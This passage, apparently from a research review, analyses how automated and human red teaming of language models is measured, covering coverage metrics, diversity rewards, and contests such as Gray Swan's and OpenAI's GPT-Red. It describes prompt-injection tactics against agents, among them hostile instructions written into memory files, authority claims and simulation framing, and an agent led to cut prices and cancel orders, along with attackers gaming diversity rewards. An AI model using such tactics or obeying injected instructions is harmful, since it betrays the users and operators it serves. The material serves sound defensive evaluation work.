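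Some evidence suggests that a red-teaming system can reuse what it learns. Adaptive Instruction Composition still beat random combination when it applied what it had learned on one model to another, and AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than four points when Liu and colleagues moved its library to requests from other datasets. A system also finds failures in the target while it is still learning. But what it has learned can lose its value when a developer updates the target, especially if the update uses the failures that the system found.

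Another defence is that a safety team doesn't always need a fair measurement. One harmful reply proves that the target can fail on that request, whether it took 3 attempts or 150 to find. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming and criticise only comparisons between success rates. ASR@150 is also a sensible measure in itself, because real attackers can automate their attempts. In three of the set-ups Feng and colleagues tested, an attacker needed between 223 and 484 attempts per query to succeed on 95% of the queries.

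### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether one method chooses attacks better than another, a tester would have to keep the following the same:

- the behaviours, the version of the target, its temperature and the maximum length of its replies
- the attacker model and the list of tactics available at the start
- the total number of attempts, including those used for learning
- the rule for stopping and the judge that makes the final decision

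A system that invents its own tactics, like AutoDAN-Turbo, becomes partly a different system if it starts from the same list of known tactics. A tester could run it both with an empty library and with the known tactics added. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by adding seven human-designed strategies, which raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to as much as 93.4%.

The comparison would also need two simple baselines. One would use random tactics from the same list, and the other would repeat the plain request as many times as the other methods are allowed to try. The random baseline for Adaptive Instruction Composition needs no learning phase. Unless random tactics do far worse, this baseline would take about as much compute as the original HarmBench test, which used around 100 processor-hours on Llama 3 70B.

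The tester should report the success rate after each number of attempts from 1 to 150, because a single figure does not show when one method overtakes another. Human readers should check a separate sample of the judge's decisions for each method and target, including replies the judge marked as safe. The tester should repeat each run, including the learning phase.

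## Measuring how much of the space of failures is covered

A success rate doesn't show how many different weaknesses a test has found, so testers can also measure diversity and coverage. Diversity is how different the successful attacks are from one another, and testers can calculate it from the attacks alone. Coverage is the share of a stated list that the tests have reached. The list can contain queries, risk categories, tactics or pairs of these. For example, the subtle setting of Adaptive Instruction Composition succeeded on 3,021 distinct queries on Mistral 7B, about 6% of the 50,500 on its list.

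Coverage also depends on when a category counts as "reached". A tester can count it as soon as one attempt has targeted it, or only once an attack in it has succeeded. Counting attempts measures how thorough the test was. If only successes count, the result also depends on the target, since even the most thorough test would score zero on a model that never fails. Low coverage by successes can mean a weak attacker or a strong target.

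### Five measures and a small example

Suppose a tester has a grid of four risk categories and three tactics, which makes 12 cells. Two systems each find eight successful prompts, each from a different harmful query. In set A, four prompts use role-playing to ask about fraud, and four use translation to ask about drugs. Any two prompts in the same group have an embedding similarity of 0.7, and any two from different groups have 0. In set B, the eight prompts fall in eight different cells, and any two have a similarity of 0.3.

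Eight prompts make 28 pairs. In set A, 12 of the pairs are within a group and 16 are between groups, so the mean similarity is:

(12 × 0.7 + 16 × 0) / 28 = 0.30

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries | 8 | 8 |
| Mean embedding similarity | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Clusters (similarity above 0.5) | 2 | 8 |
| Filled cells | 2 of 12 (17%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Entropy over cells | 1 bit | 3 bits |

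The first two measures don't distinguish the sets, although set B covers four times as many cells. An average can be the same whether the prompts are all moderately different from one another or form two tight groups.

Entropy measures how evenly the successes are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of successes in cell i. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2 to the power of H equally used cells, so set A's 1 bit means two cells and set B's 3 bits mean eight. Entropy can be low even when coverage is high. If 93 of 100 successes fall in one cell and the other seven fall in seven different cells, coverage is again 8 of 12, but the entropy is only 0.56 bits, or about 1.5 equally used cells. Coverage counts a cell as covered after a single success, which may have been luck or a mistake by the judge.

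Counting clusters doesn't require a list of categories, but the count depends on how the tester measures similarity. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped 3,139 prompts once using embeddings and once using a model that predicts whether one text implies another. The same threshold produced different groups under the two measures. When the clustering method linked chains of neighbouring prompts, the implication-based measure produced a few large groups that mixed unrelated topics.

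Shelar and Desell then used such groups to guide an evolutionary search, running each version of the search ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run. The strongest prompts became less varied in every version, and keeping more groups didn't reliably keep them more varied. A cluster count is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the similarity measure, threshold and clustering method.

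### Rainbow Teaming: one prompt per cell

A system can make coverage the goal of the search instead of measuring it after a run. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. (Liu and colleagues counted eight styles, but the safety experiments used ten.) Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found for it so far. The method adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015. After filling the grid with initial prompts, it repeats three steps.

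1. The system picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. An attacker model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its style. The system discards the result if the wording is too close to the original.
3. The target answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer several times with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

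A prompt that works in one cell can therefore become the starting point for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested two versions without this feature. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Both had lower success rates than the full method.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all four now out of date. The score is closer to coverage, since 92% means that about 92 of the 100 cells held a working prompt, though Samvelyan and colleagues call it an attack success rate. Each cell got an average of 20 rounds, and failed prompts don't lower the score, so the 92% can't be compared with a success rate per attempt.

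The cell labels are also uncertain. Rainbow Teaming files a prompt under the style that the attacker model was told to use, without checking whether the finished prompt uses it. The GPT-4 judge counted any unsafe answer as a success, even one that didn't fit the cell's risk category. A second judge, Llama Guard, counted only answers that violated the cell's category, and its results were similar.

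### What later grid searches changed

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. Its judge gives each answer a probability of being unsafe, and the system stores every prompt whose answer scores above 0.6. Scoring answers one at a time replaces the slow comparison of pairs. Against one model, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

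That comparison shows little, because Rainbow Teaming can store only one prompt in each of its 100 cells. The two methods had about the same diversity of wording. A fairer test used a version of RainbowPlus that also kept only the best prompt per cell. With starting prompts from one public list, 95.55% of this version's prompts succeeded against Ministral 8B, a small model from 2024, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. The extra prompts that the full version stores are useful as training data, but they don't extend coverage, since the grid is the same size.

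Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use the grid to train the attackers. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. The system trains four attacker models and gives each one its own share of the styles. It rewards an attacker by multiplying three probabilities:

reward = P(answer is unsafe) × P(right risk category) × P(right style)

Judge models estimate all three from the finished prompt and the answer, so an attack that succeeds in the wrong cell gets little reward. This partly fixes the labelling problem in Rainbow Teaming, though the judges can also be wrong.

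Wang and colleagues report two scores. Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by 154. The QD-Score (for "quality-diversity") is the sum of the unsafe probabilities of the best prompts in each filled cell. A system that fills 100 cells with prompts whose unsafe probability is 0.1 has a coverage of 65% and a QD-Score of 10. Another that fills 50 cells with prompts at 0.9 has a coverage of 32% and a QD-Score of 45. The second system found more real failures, so coverage can mislead if a weak prompt is enough to fill a cell.

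The system improved coverage by 27.63% and the QD-Score by 25.97% over earlier methods, including Lee and colleagues' method, which trains an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward. Some advantage was to be expected, because the earlier methods don't reward an attacker for filling this grid.

A search can fill cells without finding a single successful attack, as happened in a small experiment by Mitra (2026), *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*. The search filled 36 of 216 cells, defined by strategy, encoding and prompt length, but none of them contained a successful attack against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The best prompts drew only replies rated ambiguous by a judge that searched for refusal phrases.

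Much of the variety in these systems' attacks may come from naming a cell in the attacker's instruction. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the instruction named a goal and suggested a way to disguise it. The attacker tended to use both, which produced a varied set of attacks. Early trials that trained an attacker on one fixed goal mostly led to simpler attacks and more reward gaming.

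### Steering towards empty cells

Several recent studies of coverage concern prompt injection against agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agent has to ignore the attacker's instruction while still finishing the user's task. The studies' coverage measures also apply to jailbreaks, but their success rates don't.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and skills in files that they reload for later tasks. Its "inject" setting tests whether outside content can get the assistant to write a hostile instruction into one of these files. Its "trigger" setting starts with the instruction already in the file and tests whether the assistant acts on it.

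The grid crosses nine kinds of harm with 12 attack strategies, giving 108 cells. According to Li and colleagues, an unguided generator tends to return to a few familiar cells. AutoRedClaw therefore counts the samples in each cell and keeps a summary of the scenarios and phrasings already used. It tells the generator to favour cells with few samples and to avoid the patterns in the summary.

In its first 500 successful attacks, the system filled more than 95 cells in the trigger setting and more than 65 in the inject setting. For comparison, 500 successes spread uniformly at random over 108 cells would fill about 107.

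However, the 500 may refer to generated samples, because the chart of these results counts all samples, successful or not. The overall success rates were 46.1% for trigger and 20.1% for inject, so 500 samples in each setting would yield about 230 and 100 successes. If each success were equally likely to land in any cell, these would fill about 95 and 65 cells, almost exactly the reported numbers. The system spread its successes well on this reading, but it did not fill more cells than random placement would on either reading. The main results also include no run without the steering, so it is unclear how many cells the steering added.

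The lower number for inject doesn't necessarily mean the search was worse there. Attacks succeeded less than half as often in that setting, so there were fewer successes to spread over the grid, and some combinations may not work.

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) generate jailbreaks from written safety policies instead of a fixed list of harmful queries. They evaluate the jailbreaks by risk coverage, semantic diversity and fidelity, which presumably means how closely a prompt tests the policy it is meant to test. They found trade-offs among the three, so beyond a certain point a system can improve on one only by doing worse on another.

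A prompt that moves far from all earlier ones may drift away from the policy, and attempts used on a rare risk category leave fewer for finding more variety in a common one. Jailbreak-Zero lets the tester adjust these trade-offs without retraining the attacker. It succeeded 99.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, both from 2024, but a tester would also need the three other scores to know how much of the space of failures those successes covered.

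### New wording for the same strategy

Without a grid, researchers often reward the attacker for varying its text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines two prompt-injection attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewards for low word overlap and for distance between embeddings. PISmith adds a bonus for entropy, meaning unpredictability in the choice of each word rather than an even spread over categories.

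An attacker can earn such rewards by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same strategy. The RL-Hammer paper itself reports this behaviour. Comparing embeddings of whole prompts does little to prevent it, because details such as names and account numbers strongly affect the similarity scores.

He and colleagues checked whether finding more attacks leads to a better defence. They ran both attackers on 560 tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three attacks not used in training.

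With reinforcement learning as the training method, the strongest of the three attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 cases (47.5%) on the copy trained with PISmith's larger collection of attacks, but in only 11 (27.5%) on the copy trained with RL-Hammer's. The test was small, though. In three other comparisons, with another training method or another model, the two copies differed by only one or two cases, and in one of these the difference favoured PISmith.

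To measure strategies directly, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. A program then reduced thousands of descriptions to a small "dictionary" of recurring components. A model grades how completely the dictionary explains any new attack, from 0 to 1. The researchers rebuilt the dictionary every 25 training steps from all the successful attacks so far and applied it to an unseen family of attacks.

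This score should rise if an attacker keeps finding strategies that the unseen family also uses. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first 50 steps. PISmith can't have lost strategies it had already found, so a falling score must partly reflect how the program builds the dictionary. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may crowd out rarer ones.

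Their own attacker receives this reward for covering new strategies, in addition to its reward for success:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability)

Success is 1 or 0, so a failed attack gets no reward. An attack that the dictionary explains completely also gets none. This attacker scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unseen family. The comparison favours it somewhat because its training used the same kind of score, and a single unseen family is also a narrow test. Still, the result suggests that an attacker will find more strategies if it is rewarded for varying its strategies instead of its wording.

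### Reporting coverage beside the success rate

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AUTOPI* that testers should report coverage alongside the attack success rate. A target is only as robust as its defence against the technique that works best on it, so a test that omits that technique makes the target look safer than it is.

In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

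Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, which works from a published list of 34 prompt-injection techniques, grouped into six classes and divided into 132 sub-techniques. In its "sweep" mode, an attacker model writes one injection for every sub-technique and then reworks those that fail. Another mode skips the list and keeps reworking a single strong attack. They compared both modes with two trained attackers, CtH and PIMiner (described in *Agent Against Agent*). They ran the tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

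| Attacker | Scenarios with a success (%) | Techniques with a success (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1 | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking one attack | 68.2 | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 | 22 |
| AutoPI, sweep | 42.9 | 31 |

The success rates were measured with each attacker limited to the amount of compute the sweep used, while the technique counts for CtH and PIMiner come from longer runs. The sweep had by far the lowest success rate and the highest coverage. CtH succeeded on about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but more than 99% of its successful injections used a claim of authority. A developer who looked only at success rates would choose CtH and might end up with training data that mostly repeats one technique.

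AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to score coverage, which could favor it. To address this, they had a separate model label each successful injection from its text, with the name of the system that wrote it withheld. They also compared equal numbers of successes, because a system with more successes usually covers more techniques. With 98 successes each, the sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. This reduced the sweep's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to about 2.5.

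Measuring variety with embeddings, which doesn't depend on the list, gave mixed results. The sweep's attacks were the most varied on scenarios where AgentDojo's own standard attack fails. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as the sweep's when measured with one embedding model and more varied when measured with another.

Damianakis and Psounis also point out that narrow attacks can make poor training data. They cite an experiment in which training a model on attacks clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%. The figures come from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the team behind PIPETTE, so it and the PIPETTE paper aren't independent evidence.

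The original results are less alarming than the citation suggests. The five-point rise in attack success was in one family, InjecAgent. In the same experiment, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6% for unseen fixed attacks and from 57.5% to 40.0% for an adaptive search, so training on clustered attacks helped overall. The rise could also be partly chance, as the whole test had 420 cases.

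The earlier paper also compares training data from an attacker with and without a reward for new strategies. Over five phases of training with the reward, the success rate of an unseen attack on the defended model fell from 50% to 20%. Without the reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. The trend was better with the reward, but the final rates are only five points apart because the run with the reward started at a much higher rate.

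### Failures that are missing from the list

Coverage depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities, because a coarse list is much easier to complete than a fine one. In AutoPI's sweep, the same successful attacks covered all six classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. A tester who reports "100% coverage" therefore has to say which list was covered.

AutoPI's list of techniques is fine-grained, but it describes only how an attacker constructs the hostile text, not where in the agent's material the text appears. A system could therefore succeed with all 132 sub-techniques while always hiding the text in the same place. AutoPI also leaves out strings found by computer optimisation. The list will grow as researchers describe new techniques, so a fixed set of attacks can lose coverage over time.

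Running several attackers is a partial check on coverage. Six techniques succeeded only for AutoPI, and three succeeded only for the systems it was compared with. If a new attacker succeeds in ways that fit no entry on the list of techniques, testers can add an entry. A person has to read the successful attacks that are hard to classify, because a labelling model that must choose from the list will assign them to the closest existing entry.

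Testers can also estimate how much a search has left to find. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next success uses a new strategy is roughly the share of successes so far whose strategy has appeared only once. If 20 of 500 successes have a strategy that no other success shares, the chance is about 4%. But the estimate applies only if the same attacker keeps working in the same way, so it doesn't cover failures that attacker would never find.

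Damianakis and Psounis cite a case from Anthropic in which training against one kind of attack made a model more vulnerable to another. Anthropic had trained Claude to recognise hostile instructions in tool results. Early versions then became more likely to follow such instructions in text that a user had pasted into the chat. A test could have covered every attack on a list of tool-result attacks and still missed this failure.

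## Automated and human red teaming compared

Developers still pay people to attack their models, partly to find tactics that aren't on any list yet. Comparing people with a program is difficult because people differ widely in skill, choose what to work on and give up when they like. Some studies from 2025 and 2026 found that people did much better than programs and others found the reverse, partly because they counted human success differently.

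### Dreadnode's security puzzles

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free website where the security company Dreadnode posts puzzles about language models. In many of the puzzles, the player has to get a model to reveal a secret string called a flag. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. They could type into a chat window or write a program to send requests. Most of the targets, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, are now out of date.

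The study's main unit is the pair of one user and one puzzle, which covers everything that user tried on that puzzle.

| How the user worked | Pairs | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9 |
| Automated and manual | 187 | 63.1 |
| Any automation (both rows above) | 347 | 69.5 |
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6 |

Crucible checks each solution with a signed token, so judge-model errors don't affect these figures. People also didn't write programs mainly for the easy puzzles. If the automation users had solved each puzzle at the manual users' rate, they would have solved about 48% of their pairs, almost exactly the manual average.

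The labels are a bigger problem, because Mulla and colleagues inferred from each session's activity whether users had written a program, rather than asking them. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. For less obvious cases they used a trained classifier and two language models, which often disagreed. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions automated, and GPT-4o labelled 881.

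These rules partly determine the result, because they count a user who typed three prompts and left as a manual failure and a user who sent 1,001 requests in one session as automated. The study therefore partly compares persistent users with casual ones. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer in total, while the most active made 37,698.

The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The first figure can't be the average across all 868 automated sessions, because that would mean about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the study's total. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 72 per automated session, which is still nine times the manual average.

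Users also chose their own method. Someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably knows more about security than the average visitor, and might also have solved more puzzles by hand. A fairer test would assign people to a method at random.

### Why manual solutions looked faster

The median successful manual effort took 1.5 minutes, and the median successful automated one took 11.6 minutes. (The paper describes manual work as 5.2 times faster, but these medians imply nearly eight times.) Mulla and colleagues point out that a user who can solve a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a program. The automated times therefore come disproportionately from puzzles that a quick attempt had failed to solve.

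The solving times also include any breaks a user took between the first submission and the successful one. On one puzzle, manual solutions took a median of 3.9 minutes and automated ones 25.8 minutes, but the means were 321 hours and 0.6 hours, evidently because some manual users came back days or weeks later. A tester who needs one quick example could therefore favor manual work, while one who has to plan a project could favor automation.

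Programs and people worked differently in two puzzle sessions. In one, a program sent 614 requests to a chatbot connected to a database, mostly small variations on one approach, and only the last one worked. In the other, a person needed 12 attempts and succeeded by presenting the request as a guessing game. The first session shows that it helps to keep trying without getting tired, but it is little evidence of how well a system can choose among thousands of tactics. The puzzles also asked for one specific secret or action, while a query-tactic system has to find failures across many harmful topics.

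### One search against a crowd

In an appendix to *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain why human and automated red teaming results are hard to compare. Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, and some entrants submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average contestant's results understate how well human testing works. Counting attempts is also misleading, because people write prompts slowly and a program may make far more attempts and still finish sooner.

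One comparison used 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both an automated search and a public contest had attacked. For each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded. The automated search succeeded on 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each.

The human score combines everyone in the contest into a single attacker. Hundreds of people could try a scenario, whereas the search ran once on each. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success on a scenario, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have raised the search's score.

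The gap nearly disappears when the search is compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. This comparison is uncertain because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The result supports opening a test to many people, but it doesn't show that a typical skilled person beats an automated search.

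### GPT-Red and the contest entries

OpenAI reported a much larger gap in the other direction in July 2026. Its attacker, GPT-Red, competed with human entries from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 464 participants tried prompt injections on AI agents. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. The participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

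OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and defending models train together. The attacker earns a reward when an attack works, and the defending models earn one when they resist it and finish their original task. According to OpenAI, the training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models.

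In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Tava's did. Training against several defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. GPT-Red can also test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red had a success rate of 84% against GPT-5.1 on the contest's scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The announcement describes these figures as shares of scenarios, while the accompanying paper calls the measure an average attack success rate.

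The 13% is probably an average over the individual attacks that people submitted for judging, since 12.8% of those submissions succeeded across all 13 models. It can't be the share of scenarios that at least one contestant solved. In the original contest, that share was 35% even for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, so it must have been at least that high for GPT-5.1. It can't be the success rate per attempt either, because that was at most 8.5% for any model.

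If so, OpenAI compared a system that could keep revising its attack with the average human entry, while Nasr and colleagues compared a single search with the best result from a crowd. Counting every scenario that any contestant solved would raise the human score to at least 35%. GPT-Red would probably still be ahead, but perhaps by much less than 84% to 13%.

In OpenAI's paper, GPT-5.5, which had no special training, did about as well as the human entries when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red's advantage over the human entries therefore comes partly from access and repeated testing, and partly from training.

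GPT-Red also had advantages over the contestants. It had practised extensively on other OpenAI models, while Gray Swan hid the names of the models from contestants. Its testing tool can return feedback from judge models and the probabilities of the target's words, so GPT-Red can learn more from an attack that nearly works than it could from a chat window. Contestants still had some chance to revise, because they could see a model's response before asking for a verdict.

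The clearest evidence that GPT-Red works outside a benchmark is its attack on an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. But OpenAI didn't ask people to attempt the same three tasks, so this wasn't a comparison with human testers.

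The results may not carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI writes that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation. OpenAI also cautions that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that GPT-Red hasn't covered.

### Cost and volume

The contest had $40,000 in prizes, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per success. These figures leave out the salaries of Gray Swan's staff, the cost of running the models, and most of the contestants' labour, since they competed for prizes instead of earning a wage.

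If a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, the runs by Zymet and colleagues on Llama 3 70B would cost roughly 31 cents per success with random combination and 7 cents with the aggressive learning setting. These successes were much easier to get than the contestants' because the target was an older chatbot and some of the failures were mild. The contestants had to make newer models take specific harmful actions and hide them.

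The difference in volume is easier to measure. The contest's 464 participants averaged 585 attempts each over about three weeks. Zymet and colleagues made 10,000 attempts in 10 to 12 hours, and at that rate their system could match the participants' total in 11 to 14 days. Attacks on agents would take longer than single prompts to a chatbot. For GPT-Red, the tester also has to include the cost of training the attacker.

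Human testing seems to be getting more expensive. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes in October 2026, more than seven times the sum in the earlier contest. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the new contest. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models. The top performer on the original platform, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent now often requires more technical skill, because the attacker has to set up web pages or other material for the agent to read.

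Gray Swan is trying to train newcomers with beginner challenges and certificates. Its rules require a person to control each AI agent under test, and it bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. A contest under these rules doesn't measure what a fully autonomous attacker could do.

Contests also need repeating because successful attacks go out of date. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none worked. New human attacks might still work, since people would adapt to the new model. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran the contest in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August.

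### People for new tactics, machines for combinations

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising approaches and programs test variations on them. Their figures don't directly support this, because users who mixed the two methods solved fewer puzzles than those who used only automation. But people often switch methods when the first one fails, so the mixed group probably contains more of the difficult cases.

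Gray Swan's contest gives a better reason to divide the work this way. One participant wrote a template that framed the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, it produced 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine of the models. Coming up with the template took some human ingenuity, but a program could have adapted it to each scenario and tried it on every model.

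A contest can also supply tactics for a system that combines queries with tactics. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in each submission, grouped more than 150,000 labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced these to 27 strategies. Jiang and colleagues had used a similar process to collect tactics from ordinary users' chats. The 27 strategies are useful for a summary, but a learning system would probably do better with the clusters, which distinguish attacks more precisely.

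The most successful strategies also differed between tool-use, coding and computer-use agents. A system that learned which strategy suits which task might therefore do better. But contestants chose where to use each strategy, so the differences could partly reflect their choices.

An early version of GPT-Red came up with attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, which OpenAI calls a novel class. Contestants were already using this approach in late 2025, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies. OpenAI says GPT-Red found it independently, which suggests that a trained attacker can arrive at some of the same ideas as skilled people, but doesn't yet show that it would find ideas they would miss.

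People also have to correct an automatic judge's mistakes. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues organised, a program scored the attacks, sometimes wrongly, and human judges ruled on appeals. Contestants mostly appeal failures, so testers also have to check a sample of the recorded successes for attacks that actually failed. When OpenAI replayed the old human attacks on GPT-5.6, its grader recorded one success, which a human check showed to be an error. People can also disagree, as Anthropic's reviewers did in 2022, so a difficult case needs more than one reviewer.

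None of these studies compares skilled people with a system that learns to combine harmful queries with known tactics. Zymet and colleagues compared their system only with random combination and other automated methods. GPT-Red is a trained attacker that writes its own prompt injections, and Dreadnode's users wrote many kinds of programs for puzzles with a known solution.

A direct test could give human testers and the automated system the same harmful queries, target and budget in money or hours, since equal numbers of attempts would favour people. Some testers would get the system's list of tactics and others would start without it, to separate the value of the list from the testers' skill. Judges who didn't know where each attack came from would assess the replies. The results should cover the typical tester, the best tester and the whole group, along with the failures that only people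 or only the system found. Another group could add new tactics while the system tests them, to show whether people and the system find more together than either does alone.
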